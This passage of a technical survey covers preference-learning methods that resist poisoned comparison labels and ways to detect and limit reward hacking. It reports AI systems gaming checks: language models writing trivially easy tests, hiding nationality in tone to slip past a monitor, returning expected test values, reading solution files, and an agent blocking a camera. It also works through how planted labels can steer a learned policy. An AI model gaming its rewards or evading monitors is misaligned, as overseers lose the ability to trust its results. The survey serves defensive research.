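| Uniform coverage: feature differences vary in every direction | Nearly ε | About 50 times smaller |
| Low relative condition number: in every direction, the data vary at least a fixed fraction as much as under the target policy | ε^(1/4) | About 3 times smaller |
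| The previous condition and a bounded generalised coverage ratio: the target policy's average features also lie in well-covered directions | √ε | 10 times smaller |

The first figure is 50 rather than 100 because the bound contains a factor that grows slowly as ε shrinks. The figure is calculated for a guarantee that may fail 5% of the time. Under uniform coverage, the algorithm can plan directly with the trimmed estimate, without a confidence set.

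The other two rates differ because their planners return different information. To find the least favourable score, the algorithm needs the slope of the optimal value, meaning how that value changes as the score changes. In the ε^(1/4) version, the planner returns only values, so the algorithm estimates the slope from small differences between them, which magnifies errors. For the √ε version, Mandal and colleagues built a planner that also returns the average features of its policy, which equal the slope.

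Taken literally, the first condition is impossible to meet. Mandal and colleagues assume a linear decision process, in which rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features. The probabilities of all next states add up to 1, so some weighted sum of the features equals 1 for every state and action. Two trajectories therefore can never differ in that direction, but uniform coverage requires them to. The same redundancy made BᵀB non-invertible. The natural fix is to require coverage only in directions where trajectories can differ, since the others add the same amount to every trajectory's score.

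All three guarantees assume an additive score. Mandal and colleagues allow policies to depend on the whole history, but such policies have no advantage when the score is additive. They leave trajectory-based rewards to future work and expect them to need different methods, because computing the optimal policy is already hard with such rewards.

### Why a free score is easier to corrupt

The following calculation is an argument, not a published theorem. In a process with 2 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, an additive score has 2 × 2 × 10 = 40 parameters. A free score, which can give every trajectory its own value, has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 parameters. Suppose a fair coin toss determines every state and the recorded actions are random. In 100,000 comparisons, which contain 200,000 trajectories, each possible trajectory then appears 0.19 times on average, while each combination of step, state and action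 appears about 50,000 times.

An attacker with ε = 1% can replace 1,000 records with comparisons in which a trajectory they chose wins. Most of these trajectories appear in no other comparison, so no honest label contradicts the attacker's, and the fit gives these trajectories the highest scores it allows. Trimming keeps the attacker's records because they look plausible, so the attacker determines the scores of about 1,000 trajectories.

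The planner then searches for these trajectories. A deterministic policy produces one trajectory for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible state sequences. The attacker can pick a bad policy and plant nearly all of its trajectories, so that it appears to earn the top score in 98% of episodes. Trajectories that win without corruption are scattered over many policies, so a planner that maximises the fitted score will choose the planted policy or one very similar.

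With an additive score, the same 1,000 records are outnumbered by tens of thousands of honest ones at every step. If the honest choices are split almost evenly between the two actions, the attack shifts the estimated advantage of one over the other by less than 0.1 at each step.

Pessimism offers little help when each trajectory's score is set independently of the others. It penalises a trajectory that has won only once, but nearly all uncorrupted trajectories also appear at most once. A planner that penalises all of them can recommend hardly anything beyond the reference behaviour.

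An attacker who can flip labels but not alter trajectories is weaker, because only about 17% of any policy's trajectories are in the data. Randomness also gives some protection in longer episodes, since 20 steps allow about a million state sequences and 1,000 planted trajectories cover only 0.1% of them. But if the start is fixed and actions have deterministic outcomes, a policy can produce the same trajectory every time, and the attacker needs to promote only that one. The 10-step process then has only 1,024 possible trajectories. Each appears about 195 times in the honest data, and 1,000 planted wins easily outweigh those appearances.

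Shared features give better protection against corrupted comparisons. If the score is w · f(τ) with ten features, every uncorrupted comparison gives information about the same ten weights, and planted labels have to outweigh that combined evidence. A score given by a known reward machine has a similar advantage because it is additive over pairs of state and machine state. With three machine states, the example has 120 parameters instead of a million. The method of Mandal and colleagues should then work on the process enlarged to include the machine state, since any tabular process is linear if each state–action pair has its own feature.

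### Guarantees beyond additive rewards

Several results relax some of these assumptions. Zhou and colleagues build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate score. They treat a complete response as one action, so the score doesn't have to split into scores for each step.

Their main change is to the loss function. DPO uses the logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.01%, the logarithmic loss is 9.2, while the squared error between prediction and label is just under 1. Replacing the former with the latter limits how much one false label can contribute. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under Huber label corruption, the value lost is at most of order

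e^(2R) · √C · (√(log |Π| / n) + √α),

where R is the largest possible score, C measures how well the data cover the target policy's responses, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of comparisons and α is the corruption probability. (The full bound contains one more factor, which is at least 1.)

Coverage of complete responses can be poor. In the deterministic version of the 10-step example, with random recorded actions, C is 1,024 for a policy that always plays the same sequence of actions. With R = 1 and α = 1%, the corruption term alone is about 24, while the largest possible loss is 1. The term falls below 1 only when fewer than about 2 labels in 100,000 are corrupt. The theorem also doesn't apply to agents whose tools or surroundings respond unpredictably. An iterated version of the method handles cyclic preferences by searching for a von Neumann winner.

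If the collector also flips some labels on purpose to protect the judges' privacy, corruption after this step adds more to the bound than corruption before it. The learner has to magnify every label to correct for the deliberate flips, which magnifies the later corruption too. At a deliberate flip rate of 25%, the later corruption's contribution to the bound grows by a factor of √2.

Learners that collect comparisons as they train face a different attack. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, targets the preference-to-reward interface of Wang and colleagues. The attacker chooses a target policy and leaves comparisons unchanged when the trajectory fits it. For all other trajectories, the attacker replaces the answers with those that a score of zero would produce. The learner soon settles on the target policy and rarely tries anything else, so the attacker changes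 fewer and fewer answers. On an 11 × 11 grid where moving right was best, the agent learned to move down.

The defence covers arbitrary trajectory scores, but it assumes a limit on the number of flips per trajectory. It repeats each comparison so often that the permitted flips barely change the win rate. It also raises every observed win rate slightly to encourage exploration, but the protection comes mainly from the repetition. The total number of comparisons grows with the square of the score class's complexity, and for arbitrary scores that complexity is roughly the number of trajectories.

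The experiment is a weak test of this defence. It compared single steps, and the paper's formulas give about 8 trillion comparisons for each queried step, of which the attacker could flip about 5 million, or less than one in a million. The agent took the best action 97.72% of the time, both with and without the attack.

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) covers a case in which the policy needs memory. The goal is a high average total reward in the worst episodes, such as the worst 20%, so the best policy has to track the running total, as in the gambling example. The per-step rewards are still additive and linear. The learner gives less weight to comparisons it has little information about, because false labels do the most harm there. Over K episodes, its regret has one part that grows as √K and another proportional to the number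 of flipped labels. Each flipped label can add five times as much regret when the goal concerns the worst 20% of episodes as when it concerns the average over all episodes.

With 20 flips in 6,000 episodes, the weighted method had a regret of about 2,600 to 2,700 across four kinds of attack, compared with 5,400 to 5,500 for the same method without weights. A third version, which ignored corruption, sometimes had even lower regret. But with 80 flips, its confidence set excluded the true reward at some point in every trial, so its guarantee no longer held.

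None of these theorems covers the combination of recorded data, random transitions, an arbitrary trajectory score and an attacker who chooses the records. Such a result may exist elsewhere, but Mandal and colleagues still described the problem as future work in July 2026.

### Several agents

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the trimmed-likelihood approach to several agents with different goals. Each comparison has one label per agent. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

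With uniform coverage, the bound on how much agents could gain by deviating grows nearly in proportion to ε. Under the weaker condition that the data cover one equilibrium and every deviation from it by a single agent, the bound grows as √ε. Both bounds also grow in proportion to the number of agents.

These two algorithms are intractable because they evaluate every combination of policies. With two agents, 2 states, 2 actions each and 10 steps, there are about a trillion (2⁴⁰) combinations of deterministic Markov policies. Nika and colleagues therefore relax the goal to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal may coordinate the agents and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. Standard learning rules find such an equilibrium one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the episode. The resulting algorithm keeps the √ε rate and runs in quasi-polynomial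 time, which is slightly more than polynomial.

This work also assumes additive, linear rewards. Nika and colleagues explain that handling more general rewards would require a corruption-robust likelihood method that works beyond generalised linear models (the family that includes logistic regression), and say they know of none.

### Methods tested on robots and language models

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduces R³M, which discounts suspicious labels instead of removing them. It adds a separate perturbation δ to the recorded winner's lead in each comparison, so the modelled probability of the recorded choice becomes σ(u(winner) − u(loser) + δ). A penalty of λ per unit of δ keeps most perturbations at zero.

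The best δ is zero if the model already gives the recorded choice a probability of at least 1 − λ. Otherwise, δ is just large enough to raise the probability to 1 − λ. With λ = 0.9, for example, δ is nonzero only for labels to which the model gives a probability below 10%. In an ordinary fit, a label's influence on the score is 1 minus its predicted probability. R³M caps this influence at λ, which reduces the effect of a false label but doesn't eliminate it.

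Bukharin and colleagues prove that, for single-step problems, the squared error is at most of order (|S| · |A| + s)/n, where s is the number of corrupted labels. If s is no larger than |S| · |A|, corruption doesn't worsen the rate. But the theorem uses a penalty so high that the best perturbation is zero for every comparison, which makes R³M the same as ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either method, and the evidence for R³M comes from its experiments.

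In the first set, a program labelled clips of three simulated robots with three kinds of error at three strengths each. R³M outperformed the standard fit in 26 of the 27 settings, although the results often overlapped. The table gives the return as a share of what an agent achieved with the true reward:

| Robot and type of error | Standard fit | R³M |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, noisy choices (medium) | 0.67 | 0.85 |
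| Hopper, noisy choices (medium) | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| HalfCheetah, clearest 25% of pairs flipped | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Ant, clearest 25% of pairs flipped | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Flipping the clearest pairs does far more damage than noise on close ones, and R³M recovers little of the loss.

Bukharin and colleagues also combined R³M with DPO to train Llama 2 7B on two public datasets of human preferences. Claude 3 Sonnet compared the trained models' responses with those of the model before preference training. In dialogue, R³M won 64.1% of comparisons and plain DPO 59.9%. In summarization, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. With 800 test prompts per task, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Training once, discarding doubtful pairs and training again did about as well in summarization (62.6%) but took twice the computation.

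R³M assigned a perturbation to 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summarization pairs. These shares depend on λ and may include honest minority opinions, so they are not estimates of how many labels are wrong.

A different defence for DPO filters the preference data before training. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) relies on the fact that, for log-linear policies, flipping a label changes its contribution to the training gradient by a fixed amount. That amount depends only on how much the two responses' features differ, so the defender can compute it without knowing which labels are false. The method removes the K pairs with the greatest potential impact, where K is an upper bound on the number of flips. A softer version keeps these pairs but reduces their weight.

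In tests on 160,000 comparisons of online posts, 30% of the labels were flipped, and the trained policy was measured by how far it diverged from one trained on clean data. When the flips hit the highest-impact pairs, trimming reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. This is close to a best case, since trimming removes the pairs that this attack targets. Against an attack designed to push the model towards a particular policy, the divergence was 0.118 with trimming and a penalty on large changes, compared with 0.130 with the penalty alone. When fewer labels were false, trimming could do more harm than good because it also removed good data.

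If the records show who made each choice, a learner can also estimate how much to trust each judge. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) multiplies the score difference by a trust value for each judge before applying the logistic function. A judge who always picks the worse option gets a negative value, so the learner reverses their answers. A judge who lies only some of the time provides less information and gets a value near zero. Flipping the signs of the score and every trust value together leaves all predictions unchanged, so the data alone cannot show which of the two solutions is right. In tests with three reliable judges and one adversary, a stabilised training method found the correct solution in all 200 runs, while standard training did so in 16% to 39% of runs.

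### Checking the data

The most direct check for corrupted comparisons is to have a second, trusted judge repeat some of them, preferably pairs with a large difference in score. If the gap is 5, two honest judges disagree on only 1.3% of pairs, or about 3 out of 200. If random flips have changed 5% of the original labels, there will be about 12 disagreements out of 200. Repeating close pairs reveals little because honest judges disagree on almost half of them anyway.

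A random sample can miss a targeted attack. If 1% of the records are false, 200 duplicates contain only about two false ones. Part of the budget is better spent on having trusted judges compare the trajectories that the trained policy produces with the reference behaviour. These trajectories will include any planted ones that succeeded in changing the policy.

Testing a model on held-out data requires a clean test set, because a random part of the corrupted data would contain false labels too. Even with a clean test set, average accuracy can hide an attack, because 1,000 planted trajectories out of a million hardly affect accuracy on the rest. Splitting the data by judge, date or source is more informative. The designer can train a model on all sources but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each source. A source that is predicted much worse than the others is worth checking.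 Bukharin and colleagues ran a related check on pairs that R³M had perturbed, and found that Claude 3 agreed with those labels less often than with the others.

The last check is how much the policy depends on single labels. The impact measure of Yang, Xu and Lai ranks labels before training. After training, the designer can refit the score without the most influential labels, or without one source at a time, and see whether the policy changes. For a free trajectory score, the designer only needs to count the comparisons that involve each trajectory the policy produces. In the 10-step example, this count would usually be one, so a single label, honest or planted, would determine the trajectory's score.

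## Detecting and limiting reward hacking

Training can produce a bad policy even with uncorrupted comparisons and a capable planner if the score it uses (the proxy score) differs from the one people want (the wanted score). Reward hacking is a gain on the proxy score that comes with a loss on the wanted score. It can happen without an attacker deliberately corrupting the comparisons, because training searches for policies with a high proxy score.

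### When two scores rank policies differently

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Otherwise the pair is unhackable. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the set the same way, and a reward is trivial if it gives them all the same value.

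In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable among the eight deterministic policies, because any difference on the proxy is at least 1 and the kitchen adds at most 1. This proxy becomes hackable if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, averages 0.5 on both scores, while always cleaning only the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the wanted score, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

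Skalse and colleagues prove that such reversals are nearly unavoidable on rich sets of policies. If a set contains a policy and all small changes to its action probabilities, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent. Considering only nearly deterministic policies, or only policies that score well on the proxy, doesn't help, because these sets also meet that condition.

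The theorem covers Markov rewards. For policies with memory, their shorter argument carries over to any trajectory score, because the value J(π) is linear in the trajectory probabilities. Suppose that scores u and v are unhackable and neither is trivial:

1. Some policy is best under both scores. Among the policies with the highest J_u, take one with the highest J_v. Any policy with a still higher J_v must have a lower J_u, which would make the pair hackable. In the same way, some policy is worst under both.
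2. Let π_λ follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, drawing once at the start. Both values then rise in a straight line with λ.
3. Any policy π has the same J_u as π_α for some α, and the same J_v as π_β for some β.
4. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than π under one score and worse under the other. The pair is unhackable, so α = β.
5. Therefore J_v = c · J_u + b for every policy, with c > 0.

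So an unhackable proxy must preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between policies' average scores. If the start is fixed and actions have deterministic outcomes, v(τ) = c · u(τ) + b for every possible trajectory. If outcomes are random, the scores can also differ by terms whose average is the same under every policy, such as a bonus for a lucky coin toss.

Step 2 requires memory, because the policy must stick to its draw. A check that covers only Markov policies can miss severe reversals. At the junction with equally likely starts L and R, let the wanted score be 1 for a after L and for b after R, and let the proxy be 1 for b after L and for a after R. Every Markov policy scores ½ on both. If both scores also include the same reward for some unrelated action, they are not trivial but still agree exactly on every Markov policy. But a policy with one bit of memory can score 1 at the junction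 under the proxy and 0 under the wanted score.

On a finite set of policies, safe proxies can exist. Skalse and colleagues stated that every reward has a non-trivial, unhackable and non-equivalent proxy if at least two policies in the set visit states and actions at different rates. This fails for a set of two policies when the wanted reward ranks one above the other, because any non-trivial proxy either agrees with that ranking, which makes it equivalent, or reverses it, which makes it hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The corrected theorem also holds for trajectory scores, with trajectory probabilities in place of visit counts.

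The definition counts even a tiny reversal. If the proxy is within η of the wanted score on every trajectory, the two gaps in a reversal, one under each score, add up to at most 2η, so they can't both exceed η. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a similar limit for errors in a learned model of the transitions. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the transition probabilities are off by at most 1%, no reversal has a gap above 1 under both the true and learned models, up to an effective horizon of 11 steps.

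### Three steps that must all succeed

Suppose a software agent has to update three services, and the work is useful only if all three updates succeed. The wanted score is then 1 if they all succeed and 0 otherwise, while the proxy counts the successful updates. One policy updates each service separately, and each update succeeds independently with probability 0.8. Another policy makes one shared change that works on all three services with probability 0.6 and otherwise on none.

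| Policy | Proxy: average number of successes | Wanted: chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate changes | 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 | 0.8³ = 0.512 |
| One shared change | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | 0.6 |

The proxy scores separate changes higher, although the shared change is more likely to produce a working system. The average count depends only on how often each step succeeds, but the wanted score also depends on whether the steps succeed together. A policy that averages 2.4 successes could have any chance of complete success from 0.4 to 0.8. Only a policy that averages more than 2.6 is certain to beat the shared change on the wanted score. The ambiguity grows with the horizon, so even a policy that averages 19 successes in 20 steps might never complete the task.

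The problem appears only in averages over many runs, so comparing single runs would not reveal it. A run with three successes has the highest score on both measures, and all other runs tie on the wanted score, so the two scores never put a pair of runs in opposite orders. Before relying on a proxy, a designer should therefore compare policies by their average wanted score on a sample of runs that a trusted judge has labelled.

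Because learning the wanted score from whole-trajectory labels can take on the order of 2ᴴ trajectories, a count of successes is a tempting substitute.

### Repeated steps and misleading plans

An additive proxy rewards a step every time it occurs, so it can encourage repetition. Skalse and colleagues cite the example of a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. Rewarding only the first visit to each bonus removes this incentive but requires a larger state.

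A judge who scores the whole trajectory can recognise pointless repetition, but the agent may use early steps to influence what the judge sees later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking if at least two of the steps are necessary for the high score. In one of its experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program that had to pass them. The model learned to write correct tests that each looked acceptable but were so simple that even a poor program could pass them, and its own program passed them all.

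### Approving actions before their outcomes

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected later. MONA instead maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. If this estimate were always equal to the best attainable future value, the rule would be the same as in backward induction and the policy would be optimal. If the estimate is wrong, the agent can still exploit a single mistaken rating, but it gains nothing by preparing an exploit for a later step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a causal model of training, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

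They compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards:

- **Writing tests.** The model received up to 1 point for correct tests and up to 1 for the share of tests that its program passed. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on high-quality tests that it had not seen.
- **Judging loans.** The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100%. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. A monitor for mentions of nationality caught almost none of this, with an average penalty below 0.002 out of 1. Changing only the nationality greatly reduced the score of the ordinary model and left MONA's unaffected.
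- **Pushing boxes.** An agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. By blocking the camera, the agent could push in a second box, which pays if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. MONA left the camera alone, but agents that optimised over longer horizons blocked it.

MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also had a frozen copy of the model complete each episode and used the result as approval, and the model again learned to convey nationality through tone. A judge who compares finished runs is also judging outcomes, so ordinary trajectory preferences can't serve as MONA's approval. The judge would have to rate proposed actions before seeing their results.

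An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer fails to foresee. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that simply returns the expected test results. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of that time. Building a good approval signal is also difficult. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the contrast in the box-pushing task, but its agents were less capable with learned approval than with ideal approval.

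### Hacked step scores and outcome checks

A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a solution. Multiplying the step scores gives a trajectory score, and training on it can backfire. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics with several signals. These are the average accuracies over their six benchmarks:

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
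|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores | 10.0% |
| Final answer; product of step scores only if all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |
| VeriGate's step signal alone | 21.7% |

When the product was the only training signal, step scores rose quickly while correctness stayed nearly flat. The model produced tidy, numbered solutions that contained basic errors. On average, these solutions scored 0.51 with the process reward model used in training but 0.03 with a second one that had played no part in it. VeriGate's solutions scored 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Checking a policy with an independent scorer is therefore an easy way to detect this kind of hacking, although two scorers may share a weakness.

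VeriGate uses final answers whenever some attempts at a problem are right and others wrong. It uses step scores only when every attempt fails, crediting each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. It compares these totals across attempts, so a habit that raises all of them equally brings no advantage. Most of the benefit seems to come from giving final answers priority, since the plain product does nearly as well in the table under the same rule.

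Adding up later scores could also bring back the incentive to repeat steps. If step scores lie between 0 and 1, ten mediocre steps at 0.5 each give the opening a total of 5, while four good steps at 0.9 each give it 3.6.

For a 7-billion-parameter model, Agrawal and colleagues report an average relative improvement of about 12% over training on final answers. Most of this comes from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 6.67% to 10%. Average accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points. Training on the product of step scores also did little harm at this size.

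Final-answer checks can fail as well. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's o3 hacked 30% of its runs on a benchmark of AI research tasks. It also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the expected test values or edited the tests instead of writing a general solution.

### Counting hacks over a trajectory

Detecting a hack usually requires a person or another model to interpret the trajectory, and both make mistakes. Roth and colleagues avoid relying on such interpretation by planting opportunities to hack. They add to text games such as Wordle a small file system that may contain the solution, source code that reveals a bug, or the opponent's instructions, and a program records when the agent uses any of them.

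Their hack rate is the share of trajectories with at least one hack. They tested twelve models, playing five trajectories of three games each in every environment. The table shows four models and the average for all twelve:

| Model | Reads solution | Exploits bug | Reads opponent's prompt | Edits opponent's prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 9.5% |
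| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% | 20.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% | 28.5% |
| All twelve models | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 17.2% |

A low rate on one type of hack is weak evidence of a low rate on the others. Many differences between models are also uncertain. The bug column covers five games, a total of 25 trajectories per model, so a rate of 36% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

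Longer trajectories give a model more opportunities to hack. A model that hacked each game independently with 5% probability would hack at least once in 14% of three-game trajectories and 40% of ten-game ones, so rates are comparable only between trajectories of equal length. However, the games were not independent in the ten-game Wordle trajectories, where each model kept its memory of earlier games. The first hack often came only after several games, and the model almost always hacked again after that.

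Hacking, which Roth and colleagues call "addictive", may recur for simpler reasons. A model that has found the solution file can go straight to it next time. Some trajectories may also be more prone to hacking from the start, in which case hacks would cluster even if the first had no effect on later ones. Replaying the next game with the first hack removed from the context would help to separate these explanations.

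Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced but did not eliminate them, while telling models that their existence depended on winning had little effect. The standard instructions didn't say whether agents could read other files, so some recorded hacks may have been curiosity or a misunderstanding. The method also requires a base game without bugs of its own and detects only hacks the designer planted.

The hack rate would make a poor training penalty because once a trajectory contains one hack, further hacks do not increase the penalty. A penalty for each hack continues to deter further hacks and is additive.

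### Repairing the proxy with trajectory preferences

A designer who already has a proxy can correct it instead of learning a new score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the proxy reward and add a learned correction g(s, a, s′) for each transition. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Train a policy on the corrected proxy.
2. Ask the judge to compare its trajectories with those of a reference policy, which may be mediocre.
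3. Refit the correction to all comparisons so far. Where the original proxy already agrees with the judge, keep the correction small. Where it disagrees, prefer to lower the score of the losing trajectory.

The comparisons focus on behaviour that training has found. In a traffic simulation, for example, the proxy rewarded a high average speed, and the trained vehicles blocked a motorway entrance so that others couldn't join and slow the traffic. Comparisons with ordinary driving show the learner that this behaviour is bad.

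By the end of training, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a tomato garden. Episodes lasted 100 to 5,760 steps. In all but the traffic task, the method had a statistically significant lead over each alternative at some stage. It worked even with a random reference policy. However, a program generated the preferences from the wanted reward, and each method had only three runs. In the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again.

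Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the preferences are error-free and based on regret, and that the comparisons cover every trajectory either policy can produce. It doesn't imply that the repaired reward is safe for other policies.

A correction defined on single transitions also can't repair every proxy. In the task with three services, suppose the corrected reward adds Δₕ for success at step h. Separate changes then receive an average reward of 0.8 · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃), and the shared change receives 0.6 · (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃). The shared change ranks higher only if the sum is negative, but in that case failing at every step ranks higher still. Adding one bit to the state to record whether any step has failed fixes this. The correction can then cancel the rewards for partial success and give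 a reward of 1 for completing the last step without an earlier failure.

### Training against the worst plausible score

A designer who cannot collect more preferences can train a policy to handle many possible wanted rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and wanted rewards have correlation r over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Training then maximises the new policy's value under whichever reward with this correlation is worst for that policy.

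The adversary's choice has a closed form. Rescale the proxy to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and let m be its mean under the new policy. The guaranteed improvement over the reference, in standard deviations of the wanted reward, is

r · m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²),

where χ² measures how much the two policies' visits differ. The guarantee applies only if the new policy stays within the situations that the reference covers. Elsewhere the correlation says nothing, and the adversary can make the reward as low as it likes.

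Liu and colleagues work with per-step rewards, but their derivation uses only linearity, so it also holds for trajectory scores. An example with the all-success score shows how cautious the guarantee can be. A task has three steps with two actions each, one of which is correct, and the reference policy picks at random, so it completes the task with probability 0.125. The number of correct actions has a correlation of 0.65 with complete success. For a policy that always acts correctly, m = 1.73 and χ² = 7, and the formula gives a guaranteed change of −0.125. The guaranteed minimum score is therefore zero, even though this policy always succeeds.

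The highest possible guarantee in this example is a gain of 0.125. A policy can achieve this by choosing one of the three steps at random, always getting that step right and tossing a coin for the other two. This policy completes the task a quarter of the time, and it needs memory to track whether it has already used its one sure step. For a fixed sequence of 20 actions, χ² is about a million, so whole-trajectory guarantees quickly become uninformative unless the reference policy is already good.

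On five tasks, including traffic control and language-model training, the method had better worst-case scores than an earlier one that penalises distance from the reference policy, and its scores on the intended reward were competitive. The better worst-case scores are partly to be expected, because the method optimises that score. The evaluation also excluded trajectories beyond the reference policy's coverage, where hacking is most likely, and reported their frequency separately.

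Choosing r is also difficult because nobody can measure the correlation with an unknown reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and picked the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin treatment. A variant that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of known features shows which features the policy is most vulnerable to, but its advantage shrank when the intended reward used other features.

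### Hard tasks with easy exploits

Optimal planning is often intractable, but even when no efficient algorithm can find the best policy, one may still find a damaging exploit. The following argument for this is an inference, not a published theorem.

Suppose the wanted score is 1 if 20 true-or-false choices satisfy a 3-SAT formula, and only one assignment does. Because of a bug, the program that checks the answer also accepts any run that begins with "true" five times. The correct assignment doesn't begin that way. A random run finds the correct assignment about once in a million attempts and triggers the bug once in 32. After 100 random runs, there is a 96% chance that at least one has triggered the bug and a 0.01% chance that one has found the correct assignment. Both earn the same proxy score, so once training has found the bug, finding the correct assignment wouldn't increase that score.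 Longer formulas make the correct assignment harder to find, but the exploit still takes five actions.

Some of the evidence fits this argument. In Agrawal and colleagues' study, the model that hacked its reward earned high step scores on problems where almost all its final answers were wrong. Roth and colleagues found that hack rates generally rose with difficulty in Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding puzzle. But they tested existing models without training them on these games, so their result is only indirect evidence about what models would learn in training.

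Computational hardness protects against exploits that are hard to find, such as forging a cryptographic signature that the checker verifies. Limiting the planner's search helps only if the planner finds acceptable behaviour before it finds an exploit.
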